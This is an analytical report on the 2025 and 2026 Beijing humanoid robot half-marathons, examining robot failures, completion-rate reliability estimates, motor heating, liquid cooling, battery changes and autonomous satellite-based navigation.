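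The clearest case of lost control was a giant robot that resembled a Gundam, a fighting machine from Japanese animation, and had fans around its arms. It crashed into the barricade between the robots and the human runners and did not continue. The Namibian reported that a robot hit a barrier after a few strides and pulled its handler down, which was probably the same crash. 季春红 mentions a windmill-shaped robot that toppled at the start, which may also be the same incident. "Lost control" could mean that the radio link dropped out, the balance software failed or the fans pushed the robot sideways. No published account confirms a lost radio link for any robot in the race.

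Overheating affected both finishers and non-finishers. Banxing's engineers sprayed their robot with coolant and had it run backwards for a while to spread the load more evenly. Little Giant, a 75 cm robot from a team of college students, stopped briefly when smoke came out of its head. Its team had planned to run only the first three miles because the robot was slow, so its failure to finish is not evidence of how reliable it was.

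There is less evidence about batteries. Ngo (2025), in *70% of humanoids fail to finish world's first humanoid half-marathon*, lists battery failure, overheating, and detached heads and limbs among the reasons for dropping out, but does not say which robots had which problem. Teams could change batteries anywhere on the course, so an empty battery should normally have delayed a robot without forcing it to withdraw. A battery that cut out in mid-stride could have caused a fall that an onlooker would have blamed on poor balance.

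Overheating can also look like a loss of balance. Banxing told 新民晚报 at the 2026 race that its robot's protection system sharply reduces the joints' torque when they reach their safety limit of 120 °C. If the left leg weakens, the robot starts to lean to one side. The operators saw the lean in time and slowed the robot down. If they had missed it, the robot could have fallen and broken something, and a reporter could fairly have called the result a loss of balance, an overheated motor or a structural failure.

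The hip joints are especially prone to overheating. Han Gang of X-Humanoid says in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that half marathons require engineers to pay closer attention to how these joints shed heat after a long run.

### Fewer falls but more withdrawals in 2026

Li and colleagues, who watched from the course, saw far fewer falls in 2026 than in 2025. Some robots broke an arm or froze, but they quickly recovered or shut themselves down. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, said in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that many of the 2025 robots broke, while the 2026 robots were fast and held together.

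In 2026, 54 per cent of the teams did not complete the course, which contradicts the claim in The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) that failures were the exception. Xu and colleagues also report that many robots fell, lost their balance or withdrew with damaged hardware.

Both impressions could be right. With 102 teams on the course, a reporter could see mostly healthy robots go past while dozens of others dropped out elsewhere. Many of the 55 probably stopped without a dramatic fall, because a joint overheated, the robot lost its way or time ran out. A photograph in Gulf Today's *Humans far behind as robot breaks record at Beijing half marathon* (2026) shows a robot that had either dropped out or never started, sitting with its engineers on a support bus during the race.

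Some teams already knew that their robots might not last. Banxing had not tested its new model's endurance before the race. A second Banxing team, which used autonomous navigation, did not finish the qualifying race a few days earlier and placed 89th. The company's remote-controlled robot could run only three or four kilometres per battery. It used power even while standing, so engineers kept it hanging from a frame until just before its start. It finished only because the team could change its battery seven times.

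The most widely reported fall happened at the starting line. Jones's *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (2026), Associated Press and The Next Web all mention a robot that fell flat there. newscontroller's *China's robot half-marathon came with plenty of chaos* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, describes a video of a robot that falls on its face at the start and breaks apart, after which staff gather its limbs on a stretcher. All four reports probably describe the same robot.

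Other robots had accidents only after finishing, so these do not affect the completion rate. A photograph in Associated Press' *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) shows one crashing into a board beyond the finish line, and 新民晚报 describes robots collapsing after they crossed it. Stopping is a separate task for the balance controller. A robot that finishes at 7 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop.

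### Which Lightning hit the barricade

A Lightning, most likely the champion, ran into a barricade near the end of the 2026 race and fell. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) identifies it as the champion, citing Adeel Hassan of The New York Times, and adds that people helped it up. Scientific American identifies the robot by its time of 50:26 and says it waited for its handlers to set it upright. The Next Web also reports that staff helped a Lightning up near the finish. These reports may all come from the same article or video, so they should not be treated as independent accounts.

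The case for the Jueying Chitu team's remote-controlled robot is weaker. It rests partly on Semafor's mistaken description of the winner as remote-controlled. In the video that newscontroller describes, engineers jog behind "the Honor robot" holding control devices. They appear to be controlling it remotely, but they might be carrying the devices to stop an autonomous robot in an emergency. At least five Lightnings finished the race, and they would be hard to tell apart in a short clip.

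Accounts also differ on whether the robot needed help. Newscontroller reports that it recovered and ran on to the finish, and doesn't mention anyone lifting it. Xu and colleagues report that one robot resumed running after a collision without outside input, but they don't name it, so it may have been a different robot. The accounts that mention help are more convincing because they are more specific.

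If the champion did fall, its 50:26 includes the time it spent on the ground, so it could have run the course faster. The organisers must also have considered the help permissible, because they still ranked the robot first as an autonomous finisher. Its run counts as a success in the completion rate, which doesn't reflect falls that a robot recovered from, with or without its crew's help.

### How replacement robots raise the completion rate

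Completion rates are for teams, and a team could finish without any one robot covering the whole course. According to a People's Daily report that Huanqiu reprinted, the 2025 rules allowed teams to run the race as a relay. At least three of the six finishers did so. Noetix's Little Rascal team changed robots once, the second Noetix team changed three times, and Banxing changed five times, averaging 3.5 km between changes.

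Tiangong Ultra is the only robot known to have completed the 2025 course without a substitute. DroidUp's robot may also have done so, but accounts conflict, and no published report gives details of the sixth finisher. Between one and three of the 21 teams, or 5 to 14 per cent, therefore finished with a single robot.

No comparable figure exists for 2026 because the organisers have not said how many teams used a spare robot. Teams had registered about three robots each, so many had a spare. If half of the 47 finishers used one, the single-robot rate would be about 23 per cent. Not every replacement means that a robot failed, since a team could swap a hot robot for a cool one before anything went wrong.

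### Estimating the distance between failures

Completion rates can be turned into a rough measure of reliability: the average distance a robot runs before a failure that ends its race. The simplest model assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every kilometre. The share of robots still running then shrinks by the same percentage with each kilometre, and the completion rate is

completion rate = e^(−course length ÷ average distance between failures)

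The average distance between failures is the course length divided by the natural logarithm of the completion rate, ignoring the minus sign. For 2025, the logarithm of 6/21 is −1.25, which gives 21.1 ÷ 1.25, or about 17 km. For 2026, the logarithm of 47/102 is −0.775, which gives about 27 km. The distance between failures rose by a factor of 1.6, while the winning speed rose by a factor of 3.2.

Half of the robots in the model would fail within 19 km, but a few would run very far and pull the average up to 27 km. This is why the average is longer than the 21 km race, even though most teams did not finish.

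The 27 km figure also assumes that each team had only one robot. If every team had a spare, it would drop out only after a second failure, so the same completion rate would imply much less reliable robots. The table shows the calculation for teams with zero, one and two spares, assuming that they used a spare whenever a robot failed.

| Spare robots per team | 2025 | 2026 | Factor of improvement |
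|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 km | 27 km | 1.6 |
| One | 8 km | 12 km | 1.4 |
| Two | 6 km | 7 km | 1.3 |

The improvement looks modest in every row, but each row is based on teams relying on spares equally in both years. If teams typically needed a spare in 2025 but not in 2026, the distance rose more than threefold, from 8 to 27 km. If they typically needed one in 2026 but not in 2025, reliability fell. Teams are more likely to have moved away from spares, because the penalties for replacements were heavier in 2026, so 1.6 may well be too low.

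The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. Several robots in 2025 failed within metres of the start, probably because of poor preparation, while heat, wear and low batteries make failure more likely late in the race. The model is therefore unsuitable for predicting longer races. It implies that 21 per cent of the 2026 teams could complete a full marathon, which is almost certainly too many if their motors were already close to their temperature limits at 21 km.

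The model also counts every team that did not finish as a breakdown, including Little Giant and any robot that was merely too slow. It treats the teams as alike, although a mix of very good and very poor robots can have the same completion rate as a field of average ones.

Reliability may have fallen if measured in time rather than distance. At the winners' average speeds, a robot would have taken more than two hours to cover 17 km in 2025 but only 65 minutes to cover 27 km in 2026. The typical team surely sped up by less than the winners did, so this exaggerates the change. Running faster also puts more stress on a robot's joints each minute, so running further between failures at a higher speed is an improvement even if the robot fails after fewer minutes.

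### The records that would settle it

Press reports are a poor sample of the failures. Photographers gather at the start and finish, so a fall there is far more likely to reach the news than one at kilometre 12. At least four outlets covered the starting-line fall of 2026, yet it was probably one failure out of 55. Journalists also favour funny or alarming failures, such as a detached head or a smoking robot. A robot that shuts down to protect a hot knee and is taken away by bus gets little attention, even if that was the most common way to drop out.

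The organisers probably have much of the missing information. The judges' logs from 2026 and the data from the timing mats, which were at the course's exit points as well as its checkpoints according to Beijing Municipal Government, should show roughly how far every team got. Dividing the total distance the robots ran by the number of breakdowns would give the average distance between failures without assuming that the risk was constant. The calculation would also need a list of which robot ran each stretch and why it stopped.

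Finding the causes would require data from the robots on joint temperature, motor torque, battery voltage, radio signal and body tilt in the seconds before each fall. An engineer could then tell whether a robot fell because it misplaced a foot or because a hot motor had already weakened the leg.

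## What engineers disclosed about motors, cooling and batteries

The teams have not published most of their temperature and torque readings, so most public information about the hardware comes from what companies told reporters. These companies sell robots or parts, so they benefit from impressive figures. The organisers timed the runs, and in 2026 judges logged the battery changes, but the race coverage describes no independent test of any robot's torque, weight or joint temperature.

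The best-documented robot is the standard H1, which Unitree sells with a full specification sheet. Unitree modified it for the 2026 race. Its weight rose from 47 to 62 kg even though the company removed the head and hands, according to Hu (2026) in *China’s Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality*. Wang (2026) writes in *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second* that the team also worked on the feet and on endurance. Unitree has not given exact specifications for the modified robot's components, according to heise online's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint*.

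Honor has disclosed less about Lightning. Its product page, which calls the robot D1, gives no mass, torque or battery capacity, and includes a caveat that its data come from internal laboratories. Du Xiaodi, the Honor engineer, gave the leg length as about 95 cm in Fortune (2026) and as 90 to 95 cm in Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026). Other figures come from Liang Hongjun, an official in Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, who spoke to China Securities Journal for *人形机器人半程马拉松深度复盘* (2026). His office promotes the industry, and he did not say who had measured the figures.

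| | Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | Standard Unitree H1 | Unitree H1 modified for 2026 | Lightning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 180 cm | About 180 cm | About 178 cm | 169 cm |
| Mass | 55 kg | 47 kg | 62 kg | No official figure |
| Leg length | No figure | 80 cm | 80 cm | 90–95 cm |
| Peak joint torque | No figure | 360 N·m at the knee, 220 at the hip | Undisclosed | 400 N·m (Honor) or 600 (Liang) |
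| Cooling | Air | No details | Reportedly an ice pack | Pumped liquid |
| Battery | Three changes | 864 Wh | 863 Wh | One change, over 10 km per battery (Liang) |
| Feet | Human running shoes | No details | Reworked foot structure | No details |

Sources differ slightly on Tiangong Ultra's mass in 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government and TechNode both give 55 kg, while *'Tiangong Ultra' robot claims victory in world's first humanoid half-marathon* (Lam, 2025) gives 52 kg.

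Noetix's N2, which finished second in 2025, was shorter than Tiangong Ultra (Zhao, 2025, *Chinese humanoid robot completes half-marathon in 2 hours 40 minutes*). Long legs were evidently not essential at the N2's average speed of 1.7 metres a second, since a short robot can reach that speed with quick, short steps.

### Torque and the length of a step

The two torque figures for Lightning leave it unclear whether the fastest robot of 2026 had stronger joints than the strongest robot of 2025. Liang put the strongest motors of 2025 at about 420 N·m. Lightning's joints are 43 per cent stronger than that if they reach 600 N·m, but slightly weaker if they reach the 400 N·m that an Honor engineer gave to Liu and Hu.

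Honor's figure is more credible, because a company has little reason to understate its own motor's performance. The two men may also have meant different joints. Strong joints were not new. The standard H1 has a 360 N·m knee, but Unitree lists the robot's speed as only 3.3 metres a second.

A fast robot still needs a lot of torque, because the faster it runs, the less time the knee has to reverse the body's fall while the foot is on the ground, as De (2026) explains in the essay *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon*. De is an engineer who wrote his doctoral thesis on hopping and running robots.

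This example assumes a 62 kg robot, the mass of the modified H1, running at 7 metres a second. It also assumes that the robot's body moves 0.8 m forward while a foot is down, so each contact lasts 0.114 seconds, and that the ground pushes along a line 15 cm from the knee.

- A 400 N·m knee can then push with about 2,670 newtons, or 4.4 times the robot's weight.
- The force builds up and dies away during the contact, so its average is roughly 64 per cent of the peak, or 2.8 times the weight.
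- An average push of 2.8 times the weight can support a step that lasts 2.8 times as long as the contact, or 0.32 seconds. In that time the robot covers 2.2 m.

With a 200 N·m knee, the same robot could take steps of only 1.1 m and would need more than six steps a second to keep its speed. Each leg would have to swing twice as often, which would take four times the torque at the hip.

Lightning's real distances and angles are unknown, so the example can't show whether its knees reach 400 or 600 N·m. It does show that 400 N·m would be enough for steps close to 2.3 m, the length the robot needs to match its average speed at three steps a second.

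### Long legs and light feet

Lightning's legs make up 53 to 56 per cent of its height, compared with about 44 per cent for the H1. The difference is probably smaller than this, because Unitree's 80 cm leg length for the H1 covers only the thigh and shin, while Honor's figure for Lightning may include the foot.

A longer leg carries the body further for the same swing. With a 95 cm leg instead of an 80 cm one, the joints can turn 16 per cent more slowly at the same running speed. The foot also stays on the ground longer, so it can push less hard. This doesn't reduce the torque at the knee, because the knee of a longer leg with the same bend sits further from the line of the force, and the two effects cancel out. The slower joints do allow engineers to fit a gearbox that multiplies torque more, so the motor has to supply 16 per cent less torque and produces about 29 per cent less heat.

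A long leg is hard to swing, especially if it is heavy at the far end. The torque needed to swing a given mass grows with the square of its distance from the hip. At 3.3 steps a second, with the leg swinging about 35 degrees either side of vertical, an extra kilogram adds about 52 N·m to the peak torque of each swing if it is 90 cm below the hip, but only about 6 N·m if it is 30 cm below.

Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that the fastest robots had huge hip and knee motors but very light shins and feet. Ding added that a robot loses energy at every foot strike, and loses less if the lower leg is light. The arms were just big enough to help with balance. Lightning has no hands, according to *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?* (Chenxi, 2026).

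X-Humanoid faced a similar trade-off in 2025. Its spokesman Wei Jiaxing said in Huanqiu's *轻量化设计+运动算法迭代 “天工Ultra”全力备战半马* that a heavy robot is less agile, but one that is not stiff enough is less stable. The team lightened the robot and looked for a balance between the two. Lam reports that X-Humanoid's technology chief, Tang Jian, also credited the robot's long legs.

Shoes reduce the force of each landing by making the foot stop more gradually. If a 1 kg foot hits the road at 3 metres a second and stops within 5 milliseconds, the average force on it is 600 newtons. A sole that stretches the stop to 15 milliseconds reduces this to 200 newtons. X-Humanoid chose ordinary running shoes for this purpose in 2025. Digitimes' *China's humanoid robot half-marathon highlights rapid advances in autonomy and system integration* (2026) reports that many teams had moved to carbon-fibre or composite soles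 by 2026, and that these improve grip and reduce vibration in the joints. No team has published a comparison of the same robot in different shoes, so any effect on speed is speculative.

### How a motor overheats

Heat rises with the square of torque because torque is proportional to the current in the motor's windings, while the heat from their resistance is proportional to the square of that current. De expresses this in a number called the motor constant:

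motor constant = torque ÷ √heat

A motor with a higher constant produces less heat for the same torque. De estimates that, for motors of a given length scale, the constant grows with the square root of mass, so a motor twice as heavy would produce half as much heat at the same torque.

This may explain why Unitree's racing H1 gained 15 kg. Suppose a 47 kg robot has four hip and knee motors of 2 kg each and its engineers double their weight. The robot now weighs 55 kg and needs 17 per cent more torque, which by itself would raise the heat by 37 per cent. But the heavier motors produce half as much heat for a given torque, so overall the heat falls by about 30 per cent. Unitree has not said where the extra weight went. Zhou Di, a technology expert whom Hu quotes, mentioned upgrades to high-torque motors.

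A motor also becomes less efficient as it heats up. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, so windings at 120 °C produce nearly 40 per cent more heat than windings at 20 °C for the same current. Common neodymium magnets weaken by roughly a tenth over the same range, so the controller has to send more current to produce the same torque. Together these effects raise the heat for a given torque by about 70 per cent, which heats the motor further.

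If nothing interrupts the cycle, the insulation on the windings can fail or the magnets can permanently lose strength. The robot's software therefore limits the current above a set temperature. This protects the motor but weakens the leg, as Banxing's engineers found.

A 2 kg motor made mostly of steel and copper absorbs roughly 900 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If it produces 200 watts more heat than it can shed, it warms by about 13 °C a minute. Starting at 30 °C, it would reach 110 °C after six minutes. A robot with such motors could finish a four-minute qualifying run at full speed but overheat early in a half marathon.

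Over a longer race, the motor's temperature settles when the motor sheds heat as fast as it produces it. Cooling that removes twice as much heat therefore allows only 41 per cent more sustained torque, and it doesn't raise the peak torque. Ding told Scientific American that existing motors could handle short distances, but that cooling was the bottleneck over long ones.

### Spray, ice and pumped liquid

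Teams without a good built-in cooling system cooled their robots from outside. Banxing sprayed coolant on its robot in 2025, and De mentions a report that Unitree gave its 2026 robot a backpack with an ice pack.

Ice and sprayed water can both absorb a lot of heat, but they get used up. One kilogram of ice takes in about 585 kilojoules as it melts and warms to 60 °C. Over Lightning's 50-minute race, that averages 193 watts. If a robot's motors produced 2,000 watts of heat in total, it would need more than 10 kg of ice. Sprayed water absorbs about four times as much heat per kilogram if all of it evaporates, but much of it drips off. Both methods also cool the outside of the joint, while the heat starts in the motor windings.

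Lightning pumps liquid past its motors, where it picks up heat that it then releases to the air. The Honor engineer gave Liu and Hu a flow of more than four litres a minute. A litre of water absorbs about 4,190 joules for each degree it warms, so

4 litres per minute × 4,190 joules per litre per °C ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 280 watts per °C

If the water returns from the motors 5 °C warmer, it is removing 1,400 watts of heat. To remove 2,000 watts, it would have to warm by about 7 °C. With antifreeze added, the water would remove somewhat less heat for the same temperature rise.

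The coolant flow is therefore probably sufficient, and the limit is more likely to lie elsewhere. Heat has to pass from the windings to the liquid, and then from the liquid to the air, which carries far less heat than water. If the air warms by 15 °C in the radiator, removing 2,000 watts takes 110 litres of air every second. Running at 7 metres a second helps by moving air past the robot. The engineer gave no figures for the radiator or the motor temperatures, and the coolant flow rate alone is not enough to judge how well the system works.

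Other teams besides Honor also used liquid cooling. Liu Dayu, whose company built the 138 cm robot Xingzhe Taishan, told Huanqiu that the team had designed a liquid-cooling system and strengthened its materials to deal with heat and mechanical fatigue. In the same report, Xing Boyang, technical director of the company Humanoid Robot (Shanghai), said that water and air cooling together had lowered the temperature of his robot's main joints from 70–80 °C to 60 °C.

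Chenxi gives Xing's temperatures as a general result for the 2026 robots, and China Today attributes them to "some teams". The figures probably all come from Xing, so they are better evidence about one team than about the field, and they were not measured on Lightning.

Even so, the temperature drop would be useful. If the air was at 20 °C, the joints went from about 55 to 40 degrees above air temperature. If they produced as much heat as before, the new cooling would be nearly 40 per cent more effective, and the robot could sustain about 17 per cent more torque at its old joint temperature. The gain would be larger if the robot also ran faster than before. Xing did not say whether the sensors were in the windings or on the joint's housing, which is usually cooler.

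Rain would have been a problem for every team, and Liang said the robots "definitely" could not have run in it. Fan-cooled joints often need vents that let water in. Liquid cooling allows engineers to seal the joint, but the connectors and battery slots would still need protection.

### The energy needed for 21 km

The energy a robot uses over a distance is

E = cost of transport × mass × g × distance

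Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The cost of transport is the energy used per unit of weight and distance, so a lower number means a more efficient robot. People use about one kilocalorie per kilogram per kilometre when they run, which is a cost of transport of roughly 0.43.

For the modified H1, mass × g × distance is 62 × 9.81 × 21,097.5, or 12.8 million joules (3,560 watt-hours). At a cost of transport of 1.0, the robot would use 3,560 Wh and need five batteries of about 864 Wh, which means four changes. At 0.5, it would use 1,780 Wh and need three batteries, though it would hardly use the third. Unitree has not published the robot's actual cost of transport.

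By the same formula, a 62 kg robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 draws about 2,100 watts at 7 metres a second, and most of that becomes heat in the robot. 2,000 watts is therefore a reasonable figure for testing a cooling system, although some of the heat comes from the gearboxes, electronics and battery.

According to Liang, a battery lasted four or five kilometres in 2025 and more than ten in Lightning. Tiangong Ultra averaged 5.3 km on each of its four batteries, which roughly agrees with his figure for 2025. An H1 with an 864 Wh battery would run 5.1 km at a cost of transport of 1.0 and 10.2 km at 0.5. Lightning's longer range could therefore come from a bigger battery, a more efficient robot or both.

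Running faster may itself have saved energy, because a robot's computers, sensors and pumps draw power for as long as it is switched on, and its legs use power just to hold it up. If this background load is 300 watts, it uses about 800 Wh in a race of 2:40:42 but only 250 Wh in one of 50:26. The difference is more than half of the energy in a typical 864 Wh battery. The background load can be substantial, as it was for Banxing's robot, which used power even while standing.

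A team could avoid battery changes by fitting a larger battery, but the robot would then have to carry the extra weight. The next table shows the effect on the 62 kg H1 at a cost of transport of 1.0, assuming a battery stores 200 Wh per kilogram and the rest of the robot stays the same.

| Battery capacity | Battery mass | Robot mass | Range | Motor heat compared with one battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
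| 864 Wh | 4.3 kg | 62 kg | 5.1 km | 1.0 |
| 1,728 Wh | 8.6 kg | 66 kg | 9.6 km | 1.1 |
| 3,456 Wh | 17.3 kg | 75 kg | 16.9 km | 1.5 |
| 6,912 Wh | 34.6 kg | 92 kg | 27.5 km | 2.2 |

The first doubling of the battery adds about 1 km of range per extra kilogram, and the last adds only 0.6 km. Heat is the greater obstacle, because a heavier robot needs more torque at every step. A battery large enough for the whole race would heat the motors about 70 per cent more than a single small one. For a robot with a cost of transport of 0.5, a battery of less than 10 kg covers the same distance and adds only 18 per cent more heat. An efficient robot can therefore change batteries less often, while an inefficient one is better off with small batteries and quick changes.

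Better battery cells would help both kinds of robot. Digitimes reports that robots in the 2026 race used semi-solid-state batteries, in which a gel or solid replaces part of the liquid electrolyte, usually to store more energy per kilogram. It does not specify which robots used them or how much energy they stored.

### From restarts to ten-second battery changes

Xing told Huanqiu that his team used to change batteries five or six times in a half marathon. Each change took three or four minutes because the system had to restart, so the robot lost 15 to 24 minutes in all. In 2026 a change took ten seconds and the robot stayed powered on.

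The robot needs a second source of power, such as a backup battery or a capacitor, to stay on while the main battery is out. The backup can be tiny, because a computer and sensors that draw 100 watts use about 0.3 Wh in ten seconds. Without a backup, the robot has to reload its software and check its sensors and joint positions before it can stand. An autonomous robot also has to work out where it is.

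China Today reports that battery changes in 2026 took under ten seconds, and Banxing's first took less than 20. These were probably among the faster changes, since teams like to mention their fastest. The organisers' timing data should show how long a change usually took, including the time a robot needed to slow down, stop and get back up to speed. For a robot running at 7 metres a second, slowing down and speeding up again could easily add as much time as the change itself.

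The 2025 winner's battery changes were probably quicker than Xing's account suggests, even if the robot's computer had to restart. Three stops of three or four minutes each would have taken 9 to 12 minutes in total, which is too long to be consistent with the running speed its team reported. Lam gives a steady pace of 10 km/h, which would mean 34 minutes of stops, but nothing else in the race coverage supports that.

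Lightning won the 2026 race with one battery change. If that change took ten seconds, and a restart had stretched it to three minutes, Lightning would have finished third, in 53:16.

### Parts from the phone industry

Honor built a winning robot within a year partly because its phone suppliers could make the parts. Lens Technology, known for phone glass, announced on race day that it had built the robot's body, including 132 kinds of metal structural parts, according to China Securities Journal. The company used steel with a tensile strength of more than 2,400 megapascals, about five times that of ordinary structural steel. Stronger steel can make limbs lighter because the parts can be thinner. AAC Technologies, which makes speakers and other phone components, supplied precision parts for the head and legs.

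Du told Fortune that Honor had largely developed the cooling system in-house. Another company, Huake Lengxin, says it supplied a key component, the miniature pump, which turns at more than 20,000 revolutions a minute and tolerates shocks. Reuters reports that Honor took the liquid-cooling technology from its smartphones. A phone gives off only a few watts of heat, so the engineers must have scaled the technology up several hundredfold.

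Honor also did much of its design work by simulation. Chenxi writes that the company could work through nearly 30,000 designs in three months, with a database of over 1,000 materials. That is more than 300 designs a day, so nearly all of them must have existed only in a computer.

Suppliers to the car industry had a smaller visible role. Hesai, a major maker of laser scanners for cars, told China Securities Journal that many of the robots carried its compact JT scanners and that it had delivered more than 300,000 of them overall. The available accounts do not link Lightning's motors or batteries to electric vehicles, though a robot maker can benefit from cheaper magnets, power electronics and cells without buying directly from a car supplier.

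Force sensors may have improved across the field. Liu Wuyue, founder of the sensor company Landian Touch, said that many robots in 2025 had either no force sensor in the ankle or one that measured in a single direction, and relied on motion sensors and software for balance. In 2026, he said, the great majority had sensors that measure force and twisting in all directions, which helps a robot detect when its weight shifts in a bend. Liu sells these sensors and gave no count, so his "great majority" is weak evidence of how many robots had them. The shift is plausible, though, because such sensors have become cheaper.

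Liang saw the supply chain as an obstacle to further progress because every company designs its robot differently, which makes parts hard to standardise and keeps costs high.

### Which changes explain speed and which explain endurance

Time spent changing batteries explains very little of the improvement in the winning time. Even if Tiangong Ultra had lost 12 minutes this way when it won in 2025, the 2026 winner was 110 minutes faster. Battery changes matter more for slower teams, because saving 15 to 24 minutes, as in Xing's case, could decide whether a robot finished within the 2026 limit of 3 h 40 min.

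Higher peak torque is also a doubtful explanation, unless Liang's figure of 600 N·m is right. Long legs, light feet and large hip and knee motors are more convincing explanations, because they let a robot run faster without stronger joints. Liquid cooling then improves both endurance and average speed, because a robot that overheats has to slow down.

The modified H1's performance supports this view. It matched Lightning's pace in the short qualifying run but reportedly needed ice over the full distance. However, the robots also differ in legs, motors and software, so the comparison cannot show that cooling made the difference.

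X-Humanoid's engineers explained their progress differently. Zhao Wen credited better motion control, communications and perception in China Today, and Xu Zhiyuan credited faster computing in Huanqiu. Neither mentioned new motors or cooling. Yet the robot's average speed in 2026 was 41 per cent above its top speed in 2025. A better control policy can get more speed from the same motors, but running that much faster for 21 km would also have produced more heat, so some hardware change seems likely.

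Huanqiu reports that many teams used the same robot model but performed very differently. Dou Yuhan, a doctoral student who wrote new algorithms for X-Humanoid's Tiangong 3.0, compared the robot's body to an unfurnished flat that each team fits out. If the organisers published results by model, the spread within a model would show how much software and crew matter. It would not separate the effect of cooling from that of leg length, because robots of the same model share both.

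To separate the effects of features such as cooling and light limbs, a company would have to change one thing at a time on the same robot. For example, Honor could run Lightning on a treadmill with the pump at full and reduced flow, and record how fast it can go without overheating its motors. If the lower setting removed half as much heat, the sustained torque should fall by about 29 per cent. A similar run with a kilogram strapped to each foot would show how much light limbs help. Honor has probably done tests like these during development but has not published them.

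## How the autonomous robots found their way

About two in five teams in the 2026 race entered robots that steered themselves. These robots ran in their own lane on a fixed course that their teams could map and rehearse, but they had to follow it for 21 km without anyone telling them when to turn.

### From a position to a turning command

Digitimes reports that the autonomous robots used onboard sensors, cameras and maps to locate themselves, plan a path and avoid obstacles. It does not describe any team's software in detail, but a robot of this kind usually repeats five steps many times a second:

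1. Estimate its own position and the direction it is facing.
2. Compare them with a map or a planned route.
3. Check the sensor data for the edges of the track and for obstacles.
4. Choose a path for the next few seconds.
5. Send a speed and a turning rate to the running policy.

A simple and common method for the last two steps is to pick a point on the planned route some distance ahead and steer along an arc towards it:

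turning rate = 2 × speed × sideways offset ÷ (distance to the point)²

The sideways offset is how far the point lies to the left or right of the robot's heading. For example, if a robot running at 7 metres a second picks a point 7 metres away and 30 centimetres to the left, it should turn left at about 5 degrees a second.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Letter from China* that the course had 22 turns and a traffic island. On a right-angle bend with a radius of 15 m, a robot running at 7 metres a second has to turn 27 degrees a second for more than three seconds. If it starts turning 0.2 seconds late, it comes out of the bend 1.4 m too wide. At Tiangong Ultra's average speed in 2025, the same delay would put it only 44 cm too wide.

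Xu Zhiyuan of X-Humanoid told Huanqiu that a robot running nearly as fast as a professional athlete has very little time to perceive and decide. If a robot takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and then moves 1 m sideways, accelerating and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the manoeuvre takes 1.6 seconds, including the reaction time. At 7 metres a second, the robot must therefore detect the obstacle from 11 m away, compared with 3.5 m at the 2025 winner's pace.

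### Satellite positioning to the centimetre

An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, which is enough to send a robot into a barrier. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) corrects the signal and reduces the error to centimetres, according to *RTK, GNSS, and GLONASS*, a 2026 guide from the robot lawnmower maker Sunseeker Elite.

RTK needs a reference station whose exact position is known. The station receives the same satellite signals as the robot and sends data to the robot over a radio or mobile link, so the robot's receiver can cancel errors common to both, such as delays in the atmosphere. The receiver also measures what point in its cycle each satellite's radio wave has reached when it arrives. One wave is about 19 cm long, so a small fraction of a cycle corresponds to a centimetre or less. To use this measurement, the receiver must calculate how many whole waves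 lie between it and the satellite.

Trees and buildings interfere with this process. Branches weaken the signal, and if it drops out, the receiver loses its count of whole waves and has to start counting again. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, which makes the satellite seem further away. CHCNAV, a maker of positioning equipment, says both problems are common in parks and on campuses, and combines satellite receivers with inertial sensors to deal with them.

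The 2026 course included an avenue of paulownia trees and ended in Nanhaizi Park, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Paulownias usually flower before their leaves come out, so the trees probably blocked less of the signal in April than they would in summer.

### Filling the gaps with other sensors

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, typically hundreds of times a second. If satellite positions arrive ten times a second, a robot running at 7 metres a second covers 70 cm between them, and the inertial sensors track its movement over that distance. They can also track it through a short loss of signal, but the error in the estimated position grows quickly. If the software's figure for the robot's tilt is wrong by half a degree, it counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration. On its own, this error would put the estimate off by 4 cm after one second, 1.1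 m after five and 4.3 m after ten.

Running makes such errors more likely because every landing jolts the sensors and every stride tilts the body. A walking robot can also estimate its movement from its leg joints because at least one foot is on the ground, but a running robot can't do this during the flight phase, when both feet are in the air.

Lidar measures the distance to surrounding objects with laser pulses. It can detect barriers and, with a stored three-dimensional map, locate the robot without satellites. But a full scan often takes about a tenth of a second, so a robot running at 7 metres a second moves about 70 cm between the first and last pulses. The software has to correct for that movement, or a straight barrier will appear bent or displaced.

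Cameras can pick out road markings, including the painted lanes of a running track, and help to recognise other robots, but cameras are more sensitive to shaking. If the body rotates at 50 degrees a second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the view shifts by half a degree. In an image 1,000 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, this smears each point across five or six pixels, and a thin line far ahead may disappear.

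These sensors fail in different conditions, so it makes sense to combine them. Lidar works well between barriers but has few features to match on a wide, empty road, where satellite reception is usually good. When the satellite signal is weak under trees, lidar can use the trunks as landmarks.

### Qianxun's part in the race

Qianxun, a Chinese satellite-positioning company, supplied more than two thirds of the autonomous teams, according to its own statement, *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* (2026). Its kit combined satellite and ground-based positioning and was accurate to the centimetre. Wu Liang, who manages the company's partnerships with robot makers, said a positioning error could take a robot off the route or into a barrier.

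If about 40 teams were autonomous, at most 13 did not use Qianxun's kit, so at least five of the 18 autonomous finishers must have used it. The number could be much higher, but Qianxun's statement does not include a completion rate for its customers or list Honor among them. A supplier would normally want to mention the winner, so Honor may have used another system or not allowed the publicity.

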